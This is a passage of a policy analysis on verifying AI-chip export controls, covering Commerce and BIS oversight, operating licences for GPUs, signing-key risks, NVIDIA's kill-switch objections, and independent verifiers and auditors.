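The government still has a stake in the outcome. Commerce may waive the act's requirements if it finds that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, harm national security, and leave it unable to deal with competition from foreign chips by other means. It must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. President Trump has also allowed NVIDIA and AMD to sell some chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue, according to Asianet Newsable. An agency whose government earns money from chip sales may come under pressure to find that the buyers are complying. Congress can object to a waiver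 during the notice period, but that period offers no protection if the agency quietly stops investigating.

Foreign governments may worry more about political pressure in the opposite direction. The act is meant to detect diversion to "destinations of concern", which include countries under a US arms embargo and any other country the Commerce Secretary names. The Secretary could add Malaysia during a trade dispute, or demand stricter mechanisms there than in neighbouring countries. BIS can already refuse licences for such reasons, but a verifier would add a way to act against individual chips after the buyer has paid for them.

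The record of chips raises a related concern about surveillance, because it would show an American agency how much advanced computing power each country has and where it is. The June text asks Commerce to propose flexible arrangements for countries whose laws protect privacy or require data to stay within their borders. For example, a verifier in Malaysia could keep the full reports and send BIS only the chip's identifier and the result. BIS would then need another way to test whether the verifier was honest, such as rechecking a random sample of signed reports.

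Such a record would also attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. Commerce is not an especially safe place for it, since hackers linked to China broke into the email account of then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in 2023. An intruder could use the record to find valuable hardware, or might alter it to list smuggled chips as licensed. NVIDIA is also an attractive target and already holds much of the same information about its own products. BIS could limit the damage by storing chip identifiers separately from addresses and leaving detailed logs with the companies, to be inspected when needed. Some risk would remain, because a list that covers every manufacturer reveals more than any one manufacturer's records.

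### How an owner could challenge a blacklisting

One advantage people expect from an agency is legal process. Unlike NVIDIA, a government normally has to explain its decisions and defend them in court.

US export control law provides less of this than most other fields of law. Huizenga's June text applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to the new rules. That section exempts decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the chapter on judicial review that people generally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company could still claim that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would struggle to get a judge to consider whether BIS had misread the evidence. The June text also applies the 2018 act's confidentiality rules, which would make it hard for outsiders to find out whether BIS often made mistakes.

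BIS's existing blacklist of companies, the Entity List, is an example of this. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote. The company may apply in writing for removal, but the committee can remove it only by unanimous vote. One department that remains suspicious can therefore keep the company on the list, even if the others think the listing was a mistake.

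Companies have better protection against fines, because under the 2018 act BIS can impose a civil penalty only after giving notice and the opportunity for a formal hearing. The Chip Security Act does not create a blacklist of individual chips, so it does not settle which of these procedures would apply to such a list. If BIS treated a chip's listing as part of its licensing decisions, the Malaysian company would have few rights. If BIS treated it as a penalty, the company could demand a hearing, but a smuggler could use the delay to move the chip.

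A workable compromise would let BIS list a chip immediately but make the listing expire after, say, 30 days unless an official who took no part in the first decision confirmed it. BIS would have to give the owner the reason and a copy of the chip's signed report, so that another verifier could repeat the check. This would quickly expose ordinary errors, such as a missing reference value. It would be less useful when BIS's suspicion was based on secret intelligence, which the owner could not see or answer.

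The act does not call for a kill switch, so a wrongly listed chip would keep working during the appeal. Its owner might still lose customers and the chance to buy more chips, and the June text provides no compensation.

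## Operating licences: when a refusal stops the chip

The Malaysian company's chip keeps running after a failed check, so the company can ignore the verdict, as can any customer who doesn't care about it. An operating licence is a signed permission that has to be renewed. It is harder to ignore because the chip itself enforces it by stopping if nobody renews it.

A diverted GPU can escape Fleet Intelligence by no longer reporting, but a licence also stops chips that lose contact, because they can't run after it expires. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this a dead man's switch, a term for controls that stop a machine when its operator lets go. The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location.

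Whoever issues licences still needs inspections, attestation or location checks to decide which ones to renew, because a licence doesn't show where a chip is. If the Malaysian company moved its chips to China and kept applying for licences, it could forward each licence to them over the internet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats location verification and offline licensing as separate mechanisms. Licence applications may also give some warning that chips have been moved. Cisco (2023), which makes network equipment, said that it monitors its software licences for unusual relicensing to catch products on their way to Russia.

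Two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed operating licences for AI chips in January 2024. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) describes RAND's version as a chip that performs a set number of calculations and then needs a new licence from the chipmaker or a third party. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module that blocks the chip unless it has an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. RAND and CNAS left the detailed engineering to others.

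### A licence check in the firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version of offline licensing that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. A licence is a small signed file with three entries: the identifier of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The example in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles. If the chip's clock ticks 1.7 billion times a second, the licence lasts

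10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

The chip uses the file as follows:

1. When it starts up, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its own memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before and that the allowance is sensible. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
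3. If the licence is valid, the chip records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
4. The meter counts down with the clock. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

The record of used licences needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests spare eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can burn only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100 and each licence burns one, 30-day licences would last about eight years and daily licences only 100 days. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. Alternatively, the chip could request permission with fresh random data each time it starts. That needs no record of old licences, but the regulator has to be reachable.

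Petrie estimated that a firmware team could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. NVIDIA's public documentation suggests that the H100 already has the main security features, though Petrie could not tell how much secure memory was free. The design doesn't stop someone who physically alters the chip, but Petrie argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

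Running old firmware is an easier way to bypass the licence check. A chip accepts any release that the chipmaker has signed, provided its version number is not below a minimum stored in the chip. If one release has a flaw in its licence check, an owner who never raises the minimum can exploit that flaw indefinitely. Petrie therefore wants the regulator to ask for an attestation report showing that the chip has raised its minimum version. The licensing authority would need a verifier to check this report even if it did not care where the chip was.

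Petrie doesn't say who should make licence decisions, but says it should probably not be a chipmaker, because a chipmaker might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. The regulator would sign the licences, and the chipmaker could distribute them from its existing servers. This would spare the regulator much of the technical work and prevent the chipmaker from approving a licence by accident.

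However, this division leaves the chipmaker with more power than it seems to. BIS would control the licences, but NVIDIA would sign the firmware that contains BIS's public key. NVIDIA could release firmware with a different key or no licence check, and a court, a thief or a corrupt employee might cause it to do so.

### Thousands of locks in the silicon

Petrie's 2025 design would build the lock into the chip's circuits as thousands of small security blocks. Each block performs a minor but necessary operation, such as routing data in one of two directions, and works only while it has current authorization. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

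Each block generates a random nonce, which the owner passes to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a licence for that nonce alone. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if it is valid, increases its allowance. An old licence is useless because the allowance falls with every operation and starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. The design has one clear advantage over attestation, because the main version of the security block contains no secret key that an attacker could extract.

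The price is a much busier signing service. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day. The authorizer would then sign

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2 billion licences a day,

or about 23,000 a second. A large technology company could manage this, but it is a different undertaking from checking each chip once a day. The chip also has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data with each request, and the operator of an isolated data centre might worry that the data hid something else.

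Petrie leaves the choice of authorizer outside the paper's scope but gives as examples a domestic regulator and the countries in an international agreement. Building the public key into the wiring prevents the chipmaker from replacing it with an update, so the authorizer depends less on the chipmaker after the sale. The authorizer still depends on the chipmaker to build the blocks honestly. To check this, Petrie proposes that auditors examine the design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

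Nobody can add these blocks to existing chips. Ansari lists on-chip metering, including this design, among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and cites a finding that no functional prototypes exist. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security, and Ansari adds another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

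Ansari also compares the blocks with two alternatives. One puts a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure beside the AI chip, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The other, which RAND proposed, adapts the performance counters already in the H100. This would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner because NVIDIA designed those counters for debugging and firmware can reach them.

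### How long should a licence last?

Suppose BIS issues 30-day licences and the Malaysian company's chips request a new one when 10 days remain. Each new licence replaces what is left of the old one, so every chip always has between 10 and 30 days left.

No chip stops if the licensing service fails for up to 10 days. If BIS decides not to renew a chip's licence, the chip keeps running for 10 to 30 days, depending on when it last renewed. The average is 20 days if renewals are evenly spread.

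A longer outage stops the chips gradually. After *d* days without service, where *d* is between 10 and 30, the share that has stopped is

(*d* − 10) ÷ 20.

A 15-day outage would stop 1,250 of the company's 5,000 GPUs. If BIS ran the service and a government shutdown closed it for 43 days, as long as the 2025 shutdown lasted, every chip would be idle from day 30.

Shorter licences make a refusal take effect sooner, but they also leave less time to repair the service:

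| Length of licence | Chips renew when this remains | Longest outage that stops no chip | Refused chip keeps running for | Renewals a day for 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25 days | 25 days | 25–30 days | 1,000 |
| 30 days | 10 days | 10 days | 10–30 days | 250 |
| 7 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3–7 days | 1,250 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12–24 hours | 10,000 |

A refused chip always runs for at least as long as the longest outage that would leave lawful chips running. No choice of licence dates can avoid this, because the chip receives no new licence in either case. If BIS wants to stop a chip within a day, it has to accept that a one-day failure of its service could stop every lawful chip.

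Administrators of ordinary software already face this choice. NVIDIA licenses its virtual GPU software, which lets several users share one GPU, through a licence server. A licence could last from 10 minutes to seven days, and lasted one day by default (Luk, 2021). Luk, who was managing virtual desktops, wanted them to collect new licences and could have cut the period to an hour. But Luk worried about what would happen if the server failed, so kept the one-day period and removed the old licences by hand.

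An attack can also take the server down. FSTEC's *BDU:2025-02195 (CVE-2024-0122)* (2025), an entry in a Russian government database of software flaws, describes a missing authorization check in NVIDIA's licence server that let a remote attacker disable it. NVIDIA confirmed the flaw, and a fix is now available. If governed chips ran on one-day licences, such an attack could idle data centres in many countries by the next day.

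The figures in the table also assume that a licence runs out on a calendar date. In Petrie's firmware design, a licence runs out only with use, so an owner could save licences for later. A smuggler with three unused 30-day licences could run a chip for 90 days after a refusal, on top of whatever remained in the meter. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more licences, they ask for attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

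The embedded blocks don't have this problem, but they tolerate outages less well. If the Malaysian data centre lost power on the second day of a licensing outage, its chips would restart with an allowance of zero and wait for the service to return, however long their licences were. Petrie recommends licences that last for days. Petrie also recommends emergency channels for delivering new licences, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device, and only these would help after a power cut.

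### What can go wrong with the signing key

Someone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and the mechanism would no longer restrain anyone who could buy them. With the firmware design, the chipmaker could replace the public key through an update, although a smuggler would not install it. If the key is built into the chip's wiring, it cannot be changed. Petrie therefore proposes separate keys for different batches of chips, which would limit how many chips one theft could unlock.

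Petrie's other main remedy is to split the authority to sign. Suppose that three bodies hold one key each and that any two can issue a licence. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

It might seem safer to require all three signatures, since a thief would then need every key. But the holders can also lose keys, in a fire or through sabotage, and if they lose the only copies, the chips stop for good. If the yearly chance of losing each key is also 1%, a rule that needs all three fails with a probability of

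1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

Under the two-of-three rule, the risk of loss is 0.03%, the same as the risk of theft. Real keys are unlikely to be fully independent, because the three bodies may use the same security hardware or contractor. Petrie also recommends encrypted backups in several places, which make loss less likely but give thieves more targets.

Coercion is harder to prevent. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the US government could use licensing to shut down foreign computing clusters on its own, and that American politicians would be outraged if another country tried to do the same to the United States. Splitting the signing key among BIS, another American agency and NVIDIA would not prevent a unilateral shutdown, because one government has authority over all three, so the signatures would have to come from several states.

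A licence could also gain new conditions after the buyer has paid. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, quotes Tim Fist of CNAS as saying a protocol could allow a model's release only if it scores well enough on a particular test. Petrie likewise suggests that later versions might license only approved workloads. Some people would welcome these uses, but a Malaysian buyer that agreed to an anti-smuggling measure might find it had also accepted American rules on AI models.

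Errors are probably the most common risk. A clerk might enter the wrong identifier, or a design flaw in the security blocks might stop genuine chips. An owner whose chip wrongly fails attestation can keep using it during a dispute, but an owner wrongly refused a licence can use the chip only until the current licence expires. In the 30-day example, the company learns of the refusal with 10 days left, so the chip stops if an appeal takes longer than that.

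Petrie proposes no appeal procedure in either paper. The authority could issue short temporary licences until someone who took no part in the refusal has reviewed it. If the review took 30 days, the temporary licences would have to cover the last 20 days. A smuggler would also get those 20 days, so the authority might refuse temporary licences where an inspector had found the chips missing.

Another option is to slow a chip before stopping it, as NVIDIA does with its virtual GPU software. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, an unlicensed virtual machine starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs, run more slowly. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working.

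A governed chip that is refused a licence could run slowly until an appeal is decided. If the chips ran at 10% of their normal speed, a hospital could still finish its most urgent work. A smuggler with 5,000 chips would have the equivalent of 500, which is still a useful cluster. Slowing is therefore better suited to a disputed refusal than to a proven diversion. Petrie's firmware design only switches chips on or off, but a later update could add finer controls.

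### Is an operating licence a kill switch?

NVIDIA publicly opposes such controls. In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, which would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and that it would damage trust in American technology. GamingOnLinux reported on the post in *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025). NVIDIA's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, where a malicious shutdown could kill people.

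The post's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA introduced in 1993. A key escrow system gave the government access to users' encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government's access made people distrust the chip. NVIDIA also rejects the comparison between a kill switch and a phone's remote-wipe function, because the phone's owner chooses and controls remote wiping. It instead compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after the sale.

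CNAS had answered part of this a year and a half earlier, in a report that says on-chip governance doesn't need secret monitoring or insecure back doors. The report likens an operating licence to the product licence for proprietary software. The owner would know about the condition when buying the chip. In Petrie's designs, the licence can reach the chip through its owner, so a regulator doesn't need remote access. The technical critic struct (2024) finds the RAND and CNAS proposals conceptually very similar to digital rights management, the technology that publishers use to restrict copying. That comparison is unflattering, but it is to a disclosed restriction rather than a secret back door.

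NVIDIA's objection to secret controls therefore doesn't apply to a published licensing scheme, but its comparison to a car with a remote-controlled parking brake still does. Even if buyers know about the control, a refusal can stop their chips unexpectedly, and their consent means little if every supplier of advanced chips has to impose the same condition.

The strongest argument is that the authorizer is a single point of failure. Ten thousand security blocks protect against an attack on the chip, but they all depend on the same authorizer, so anyone who can stop its service can eventually stop the chips. Split keys and long licences reduce this danger but don't remove it. CNAS itself warns that existing commercial mechanisms need hardening before anyone relies on them against a determined opponent.

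NVIDIA's position also has a weakness, because GPU owners already depend on NVIDIA's firmware-signing key. Someone with that key could sign a harmful update that a GPU would accept as genuine. But the owner can refuse to install an update, while a chip that needs a licence stops if its owner does nothing. An operating licence would therefore add a more serious danger to the existing one.

The prospect of more sales might change NVIDIA's mind. Both CNAS and Petrie suggest that the US government could let chipmakers sell chips that need operating licences to customers who are otherwise off limits. The CNAS report proposes starting with chips already due to go to countries with a high risk of diversion. This is a more sensible place to test the idea than an air-traffic system, and buyers there would at least get chips that BIS might otherwise deny them.

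### When vendors stopped renewing Russian licences

Foreign buyers have some evidence of how American companies handle licences during a political conflict. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, NVIDIA stopped selling and renewing licences in Russia for the software that lets several users share a server's GPUs. *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies* (Andreikovets) cites the Russian newspaper Kommersant for the news, and *The technology company “Nvidia” has finally left Russia* (Kholodnova) dates the decision to July. A gaming server with two NVIDIA cards could serve eight players at once with the licences, but only two without them.

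Neither account reports that NVIDIA switched off a licence server or cancelled licences already in force. The case is still similar to that of governed chips, because an authorizer could stop those chips simply by not renewing their licences. However, the Russian companies kept the basic use of their GPUs, which they would have lost if the licence had covered the chip itself.

Other software companies did much the same. Parallels, citing sanctions, made licence renewal and product activation unavailable in Russia and Belarus. Microsoft told Russian businesses in 2023 that it would stop renewing their licences from October, according to The Record's *Microsoft to freeze license extensions for Russian companies*.

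The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024) reports that in May 2024 Microsoft went beyond refusing renewals and began to disconnect corporate customers from its cloud products, according to Softline, a Russian distributor. The article links the ban to European Union sanctions. Although this case involved cloud services, a buyer of licensed chips might also have to consider the laws of more than one foreign government.

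These measures applied to customers across a whole country, whether or not they had done anything wrong. Many people will think that was justified in Russia's case. A Malaysian ministry would still have to consider what would happen to the country's hospitals and universities if Malaysia had a dispute with Washington, and how long they would have to prepare. Microsoft gave its Russian customers two months' notice in 2023, but under the 30-day licence in the example, some chips would stop after 10 days.

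## Independent companies and accredited auditors as verifiers

A government that doesn't want to depend on NVIDIA or BIS could ask another company to check its chips. Several companies offer, or propose to offer, parts of this service, but most still need NVIDIA's help. They also have their own customers and commercial interests.

### Intel's verdict on NVIDIA's GPUs

Intel Trust Authority, the online verifier that Intel recommended when it closed its older service, can check a server's Intel processor together with up to eight NVIDIA GPUs. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, call it an "independent trust service". As Intel (2026) describes the process, a check on a server in the Malaysian data centre would run like this:

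1. Intel's software on the server collects signed evidence from the processor and from each GPU.
2. It sends all the evidence to Trust Authority, which checks the processor's part and forwards the rest to NRAS.
3. NRAS checks the GPUs and returns a signed token.
4. Trust Authority checks the certificate behind that token, puts NVIDIA's results inside its own verdict and signs the whole.

Intel therefore signs the GPU part of the verdict, but NVIDIA makes the judgment. If NVIDIA's NRAS returned a false pass, Intel's Trust Authority would relay it. Intel also checks its own processors, so each company is still judging its own product.

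The service is still independent of the cloud company that runs the server. A bank renting a machine needs that independence, and it would help BIS too, because the Malaysian company couldn't edit the result. BIS would also learn more from the combined verdict than from NRAS alone, because the processor's evidence identifies the protected software that uses the GPUs. However, Intel allows for the GPUs being in a different server from the processor, so a combined pass doesn't prove that both are in the same building.

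Adding a company to the chain makes outages more likely. If Trust Authority and NVIDIA's three services each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four work

0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996, or 99.6% of the time.

Checks would be impossible for about 35 hours a year, compared with 26 for NVIDIA's services alone. Intel also warns that the nonce may expire if NRAS responds slowly, and that NRAS may limit requests without an NVIDIA access key. A customer who chose Trust Authority to avoid dealing with NVIDIA might therefore still need an NVIDIA account.

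A regulator who wants a verdict independent of NVIDIA's should ask for Intel Trust Authority's optional local verifier, which compares the GPU measurements itself instead of calling NVIDIA's NRAS. NVIDIA could then cause a false pass only through its certificates and published data, and other verifiers could examine that data too. Intel is still improving the local verifier's error handling.

### How far an outsider can get without the chipmaker

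Open-source code doesn't guarantee independence either. Trustee normally relies on NRAS for GPUs, and Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* describes the same arrangement for the company's build of Trustee. A regulator choosing an open-source verifier should therefore check where it sends evidence as well as who wrote the code.

*TrustMee* addresses a different weakness in Trustee, which contains 11 pieces of code for reading different kinds of evidence. The operator must keep them all up to date, and an attacker who exploited a bug in one could falsify verdicts on every kind of device. With TrustMee, the device instead supplies or names the program that reads its evidence. The verifier runs this program in a sandbox, where it cannot reach the key that signs verdicts. The verdict includes the program's fingerprint and, if someone signed the program, the signer's public key. A smuggler could submit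 a program that passes any evidence, but a relying party that accepts only approved programs would reject the result.

The sandbox adds little time. TrustMee was slightly faster than Trustee's existing code for two Intel technologies. For AMD processors it took 3.67 times as long, but the difference fell below 3 milliseconds when the program could use the verifier's own cryptographic functions.

The chipmaker would normally write the verification program, but outsiders can also write it. TrustMee uses an independently written verification library because Intel's was not easy to adapt. The prototype doesn't cover NVIDIA GPUs, so someone would still have to write a program for them. TrustMee also suggests that a program's owner could keep it encrypted from outsiders while the verifier runs it. This would protect trade secrets, but a regulator should refuse such a program because nobody else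 could examine the rules behind its verdicts.

None of this replaces the chipmaker's data. A device can attach certificates to its evidence, which spares the verifier a call to the chipmaker during the check, but AMD, Intel or NVIDIA must have issued them first. Intel's sample verdict for a Blackwell GPU gives some idea of how long an outside verifier could continue with stored copies if NVIDIA stopped cooperating:

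| What NVIDIA supplies | Expiry date in Intel's sample | What the verifier could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own certificates | 31 December 9999 | No replacement needed |
| Reference values for the VBIOS | 17 October 2027 | Accept the expired file, or use measurements from a GPU it trusts |
| Reference values for the driver | 8 December 2027 | The same |
| Certificate status answers | Not shown; NVIDIA sets it for each answer | Rely on its own blacklist |

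The verifier could recognise this GPU indefinitely and check the GPU's current firmware for about ten months from early December 2026. It would not learn of new revocations by NVIDIA or have reference values for new firmware. Its blacklist could include chips that inspectors had found missing, but not stolen keys that only NVIDIA knew about.

Even the GPU's identity is reliable only while its key stays secret. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying GPUs without a key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, which a test program can measure. Someone would run the program on every GPU before it is sold and record the results. Later, a server would send the GPU a new challenge, compare the answer with the record and time the reply.

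An independent company that kept records of GPU fingerprints would take over part of NVIDIA's job of issuing device certificates. It would still need access to every new GPU before the sale, so NVIDIA or its manufacturers would have to cooperate. Tee and Happel re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. If one check in 1,000 failed by mistake, about 100 out of 100,000 genuine GPUs would fail in each round. A fingerprint wouldn't show which firmware the GPU was running.

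Closed firmware, which outsiders can't inspect, is a harder problem to solve. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to develop a guarantee processor with an open design that independent experts could search for flaws and back doors. The programme would produce a mature prototype and leave production to industry. An outside verifier would know much better what a signature from such a processor proved, but the new processor wouldn't help with chips already in use.

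### Companies that sell location checks

GeoComply, best known for checking where online gamblers are, now offers location checks for AI chips. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the landmark method and calls the chip's private key "unextractable". That description is too confident, since Tee and Happel designed their fingerprints because someone with physical access might extract the key.

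GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* emphasises the company's experience in regulated industries such as online gambling, its global infrastructure and its methods for detecting anomalies. This experience is relevant, but a smuggler may control the data centre, its network and the chip itself, whereas a gambler usually controls only a phone or a laptop.

Lucid Computing is a smaller company working on the same problem. MATS, a research training programme, lists Kristian Rönn as Lucid's chief executive and co-founder. He previously worked on global catastrophic risks at the University of Oxford. Neither Lucid nor GeoComply sells AI chips, so neither loses a sale when a customer fails verification. But both would gain from a law that made location checks compulsory, and GeoComply cites the Chip Security Act when promoting its service.

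Public evidence that the method works is still limited. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) mentions a successful but "rudimentary" prototype on NVIDIA H100s. That prototype doesn't show how either company's service would perform against a hostile operator. In a convincing test, an outside team would move some of 100 chips and try to disguise the move, and the company would then try to identify the missing ones.

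Such a test should include private fibre links, which Avellar and Grunewald warn could make a chip seem closer than it is. A private link can be faster than ordinary internet routes. For example, a direct link from Shenzhen to Singapore, about 2,600 km away, could return a signal in 26 milliseconds. If the verifier assumed at most 50 km of distance per millisecond of delay, as might be typical on a slow route, it would wrongly place the chip within 1,300 km. If it used the physical limit of 100 km per millisecond, it would correctly place the chip within 2,600 km.

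Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop. They expect chipmakers to provide both. An independent company could afford to run the servers, but it couldn't install new firmware on NVIDIA's chips without NVIDIA's signature.

### Accredited auditors

Remote checks can't find a chip that has stopped responding, so someone eventually has to visit the site. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes giving this work to for-profit auditors. BIS would accredit and oversee them, and importers of certain products would have to hire one. No such accreditation system exists yet.

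Avellar and Grunewald describe a procedure in which the auditor receives an inventory, a map of the server racks and the names of the company's representatives before the visit. The names matter because, in the case involving replica servers, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. On site, the auditor checks the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and tests whether the equipment works. Since serial numbers can be false, the strongest confirmation is a signed report from a chip that is switched on, and the auditor needs a verifier to check that report.

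The auditor could also select chips at random and require the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose that the Malaysian company had secretly moved 500 of its 5,000 GPUs. A request for 30 would include at least one missing GPU with a probability of about

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96, or 96%.

If the company had moved only 50, the probability would be about 26%. Avellar and Grunewald expect such requests to add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centres already make. But at the 0.45% annual rate they cite, the company would replace about 22 GPUs a year, so a yearly request for 30 would more than double its replacements. The burden would still be modest, because 30 is less than 1% of the company's GPUs.

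*Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper from the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, proposes a larger role for third parties. An independent firm would be involved from the data centre's design onward, monitor compliance continuously and report to the government. It would check where the chips were, who used them and for what purpose. Smaller or less risky sites would need lighter checks.

Alvarez & Marsal would profit from this proposal, as the white paper discloses. The firm is the Commerce-approved security consultant for the GPUs in Shaheen III, a supercomputer at the Saudi university KAUST. While at another firm, members of its team also helped design controls for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

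These two projects are also the white paper's main evidence. It notes that Shaheen III is the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East and that G42 has produced advanced language models. These results show that strict controls need not prevent good research, but not that the monitors would catch a diversion. The white paper concedes that both projects had unusual advantages, including individually negotiated licence conditions and support from heads of state.

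Alvarez & Marsal expect the full scheme to take 12 to 36 months to set up and to account for a single-digit percentage of the programme's total cost, or $10 million to $90 million for a $1 billion programme. Experts who understand both export rules and AI security are scarce.

The white paper calls for accreditation, performance criteria and controls on conflicts of interest, but leaves the details as "open design questions". It also raises concentration and liability without settling them. A planned annex would cover all of these except concentration.

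BIS could test candidates for accreditation on a data centre containing replica servers and see whether they notice the replicas. The proposal itself creates part of the conflict of interest, because a firm that helped design the controls would later have to report when those controls failed. BIS could prevent this by requiring different firms for the two jobs.

Concentration among auditors would weaken BIS's control over them. If one firm monitored half of all large sites, BIS could hardly withdraw that firm's accreditation without leaving those sites unmonitored. Each site could name a substitute auditor in advance, though the shortage of experts would make this difficult.

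Auditors also depend on what the owner gives them. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) warns that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are essentially companies' statements about themselves, and that smugglers will not admit to smuggling in them. A signed report from a chip is better evidence than a letter, but even a skilled auditor has to compare the owner's records with outside information to find out who rented the chip.

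### A shared list for many makers' products

An industry body could take on the narrower job of publishing security information about many companies' products. The FIDO Alliance, which writes standards for login devices such as security keys, already does this. Its Metadata Service publishes a signed file listing device models, the root certificates for checking their attestations, and their security status, such as a certification or a known compromise. Websites download the file and decide for themselves which models to accept. Manufacturers supply much of the information, so users of the service still depend on them. The file covers models rather than individual devices, so a similar service for AI chips could report a flaw in a model but could not blacklist a single smuggled GPU. Regulators would still not have to collect certificates from every chipmaker themselves, and any government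 could keep a copy of the file.

### Who pays the auditor, and who can dismiss it

Under Grunewald's proposal, the importer hires the auditor. The Malaysian company would be paying for an inspection that could cost it its export licence, so it might look for a lenient firm. Suppose that the auditor earns $500,000 a year from this client and expects to keep it for five years. Reporting a diversion would cost the auditor $2.5 million in fees. If BIS had a 5% chance of discovering a false pass, lying would be unprofitable on average only if the penalty exceeded

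$2.5 million ÷ 0.05 = $50 million.

If BIS rechecked enough evidence to raise that chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $5 million would be enough. Signed attestation reports would be easy to recheck because BIS could run them through its own verifier, whereas rechecking a site visit would mean sending another inspector.

BIS could instead choose the auditor and collect the fee from the importer. The auditor would then have no reason to please the Malaysian company, but it might hesitate to clear a company that BIS already suspected. Appointing the auditor for a fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would reduce the pressure from both sides.

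NVIDIA could put an outside verifier out of business by cutting off its access to data, even though NVIDIA has no formal power to dismiss it. The verifier would need a contract or a law that guaranteed its access. Otherwise, it might avoid publishing criticism of NVIDIA's products.

### Whose law applies, and what a verifier may do

Malaysian officials who distrust NVIDIA because it must obey American orders would gain little from switching to Intel or to an American consulting firm. A Malaysian auditor would be subject to Malaysian courts, but if BIS accredited it, BIS could threaten to withdraw the accreditation. The auditor might also have to choose between a BIS request for tenants' records and a Malaysian law against handing them over. A private company can stay neutral between a chipmaker and its customer much more easily than between two governments when one of them controls its accreditation.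 Some proposals therefore rely on bodies that several states would run jointly.

An outside verifier should probably only report its findings. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to control chips through mobile networks, points out that landmark checks and NVIDIA's telemetry produce only a report and leave enforcement to others. It proposes hardware that would itself act against a chip outside its authorised region. This would be faster, but a private verifier's mistake could stop a lawful owner's chips before anyone had reviewed the case. If the verifier instead sent the signed evidence to BIS, BIS could repeat the check before acting.

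A false report could still delay a licence renewal or scare away customers. As with a BIS blacklisting, the owner should receive a copy and be able to respond, unless the warning would help a smuggler move more chips.

A false pass raises the question of who is liable. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under current US rules, NVIDIA and server manufacturers aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips unless they know the reseller intends to divert them. A clean audit could help them argue that they didn't know. BIS already forbids exporters from avoiding inconvenient facts, and it could add that a clean audit doesn't excuse them from investigating other warning signs. The auditor should also be liable for careless work, so that others don't bear the losses from its mistakes.

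## Foreign governments: China's objections and designs that several states could run together

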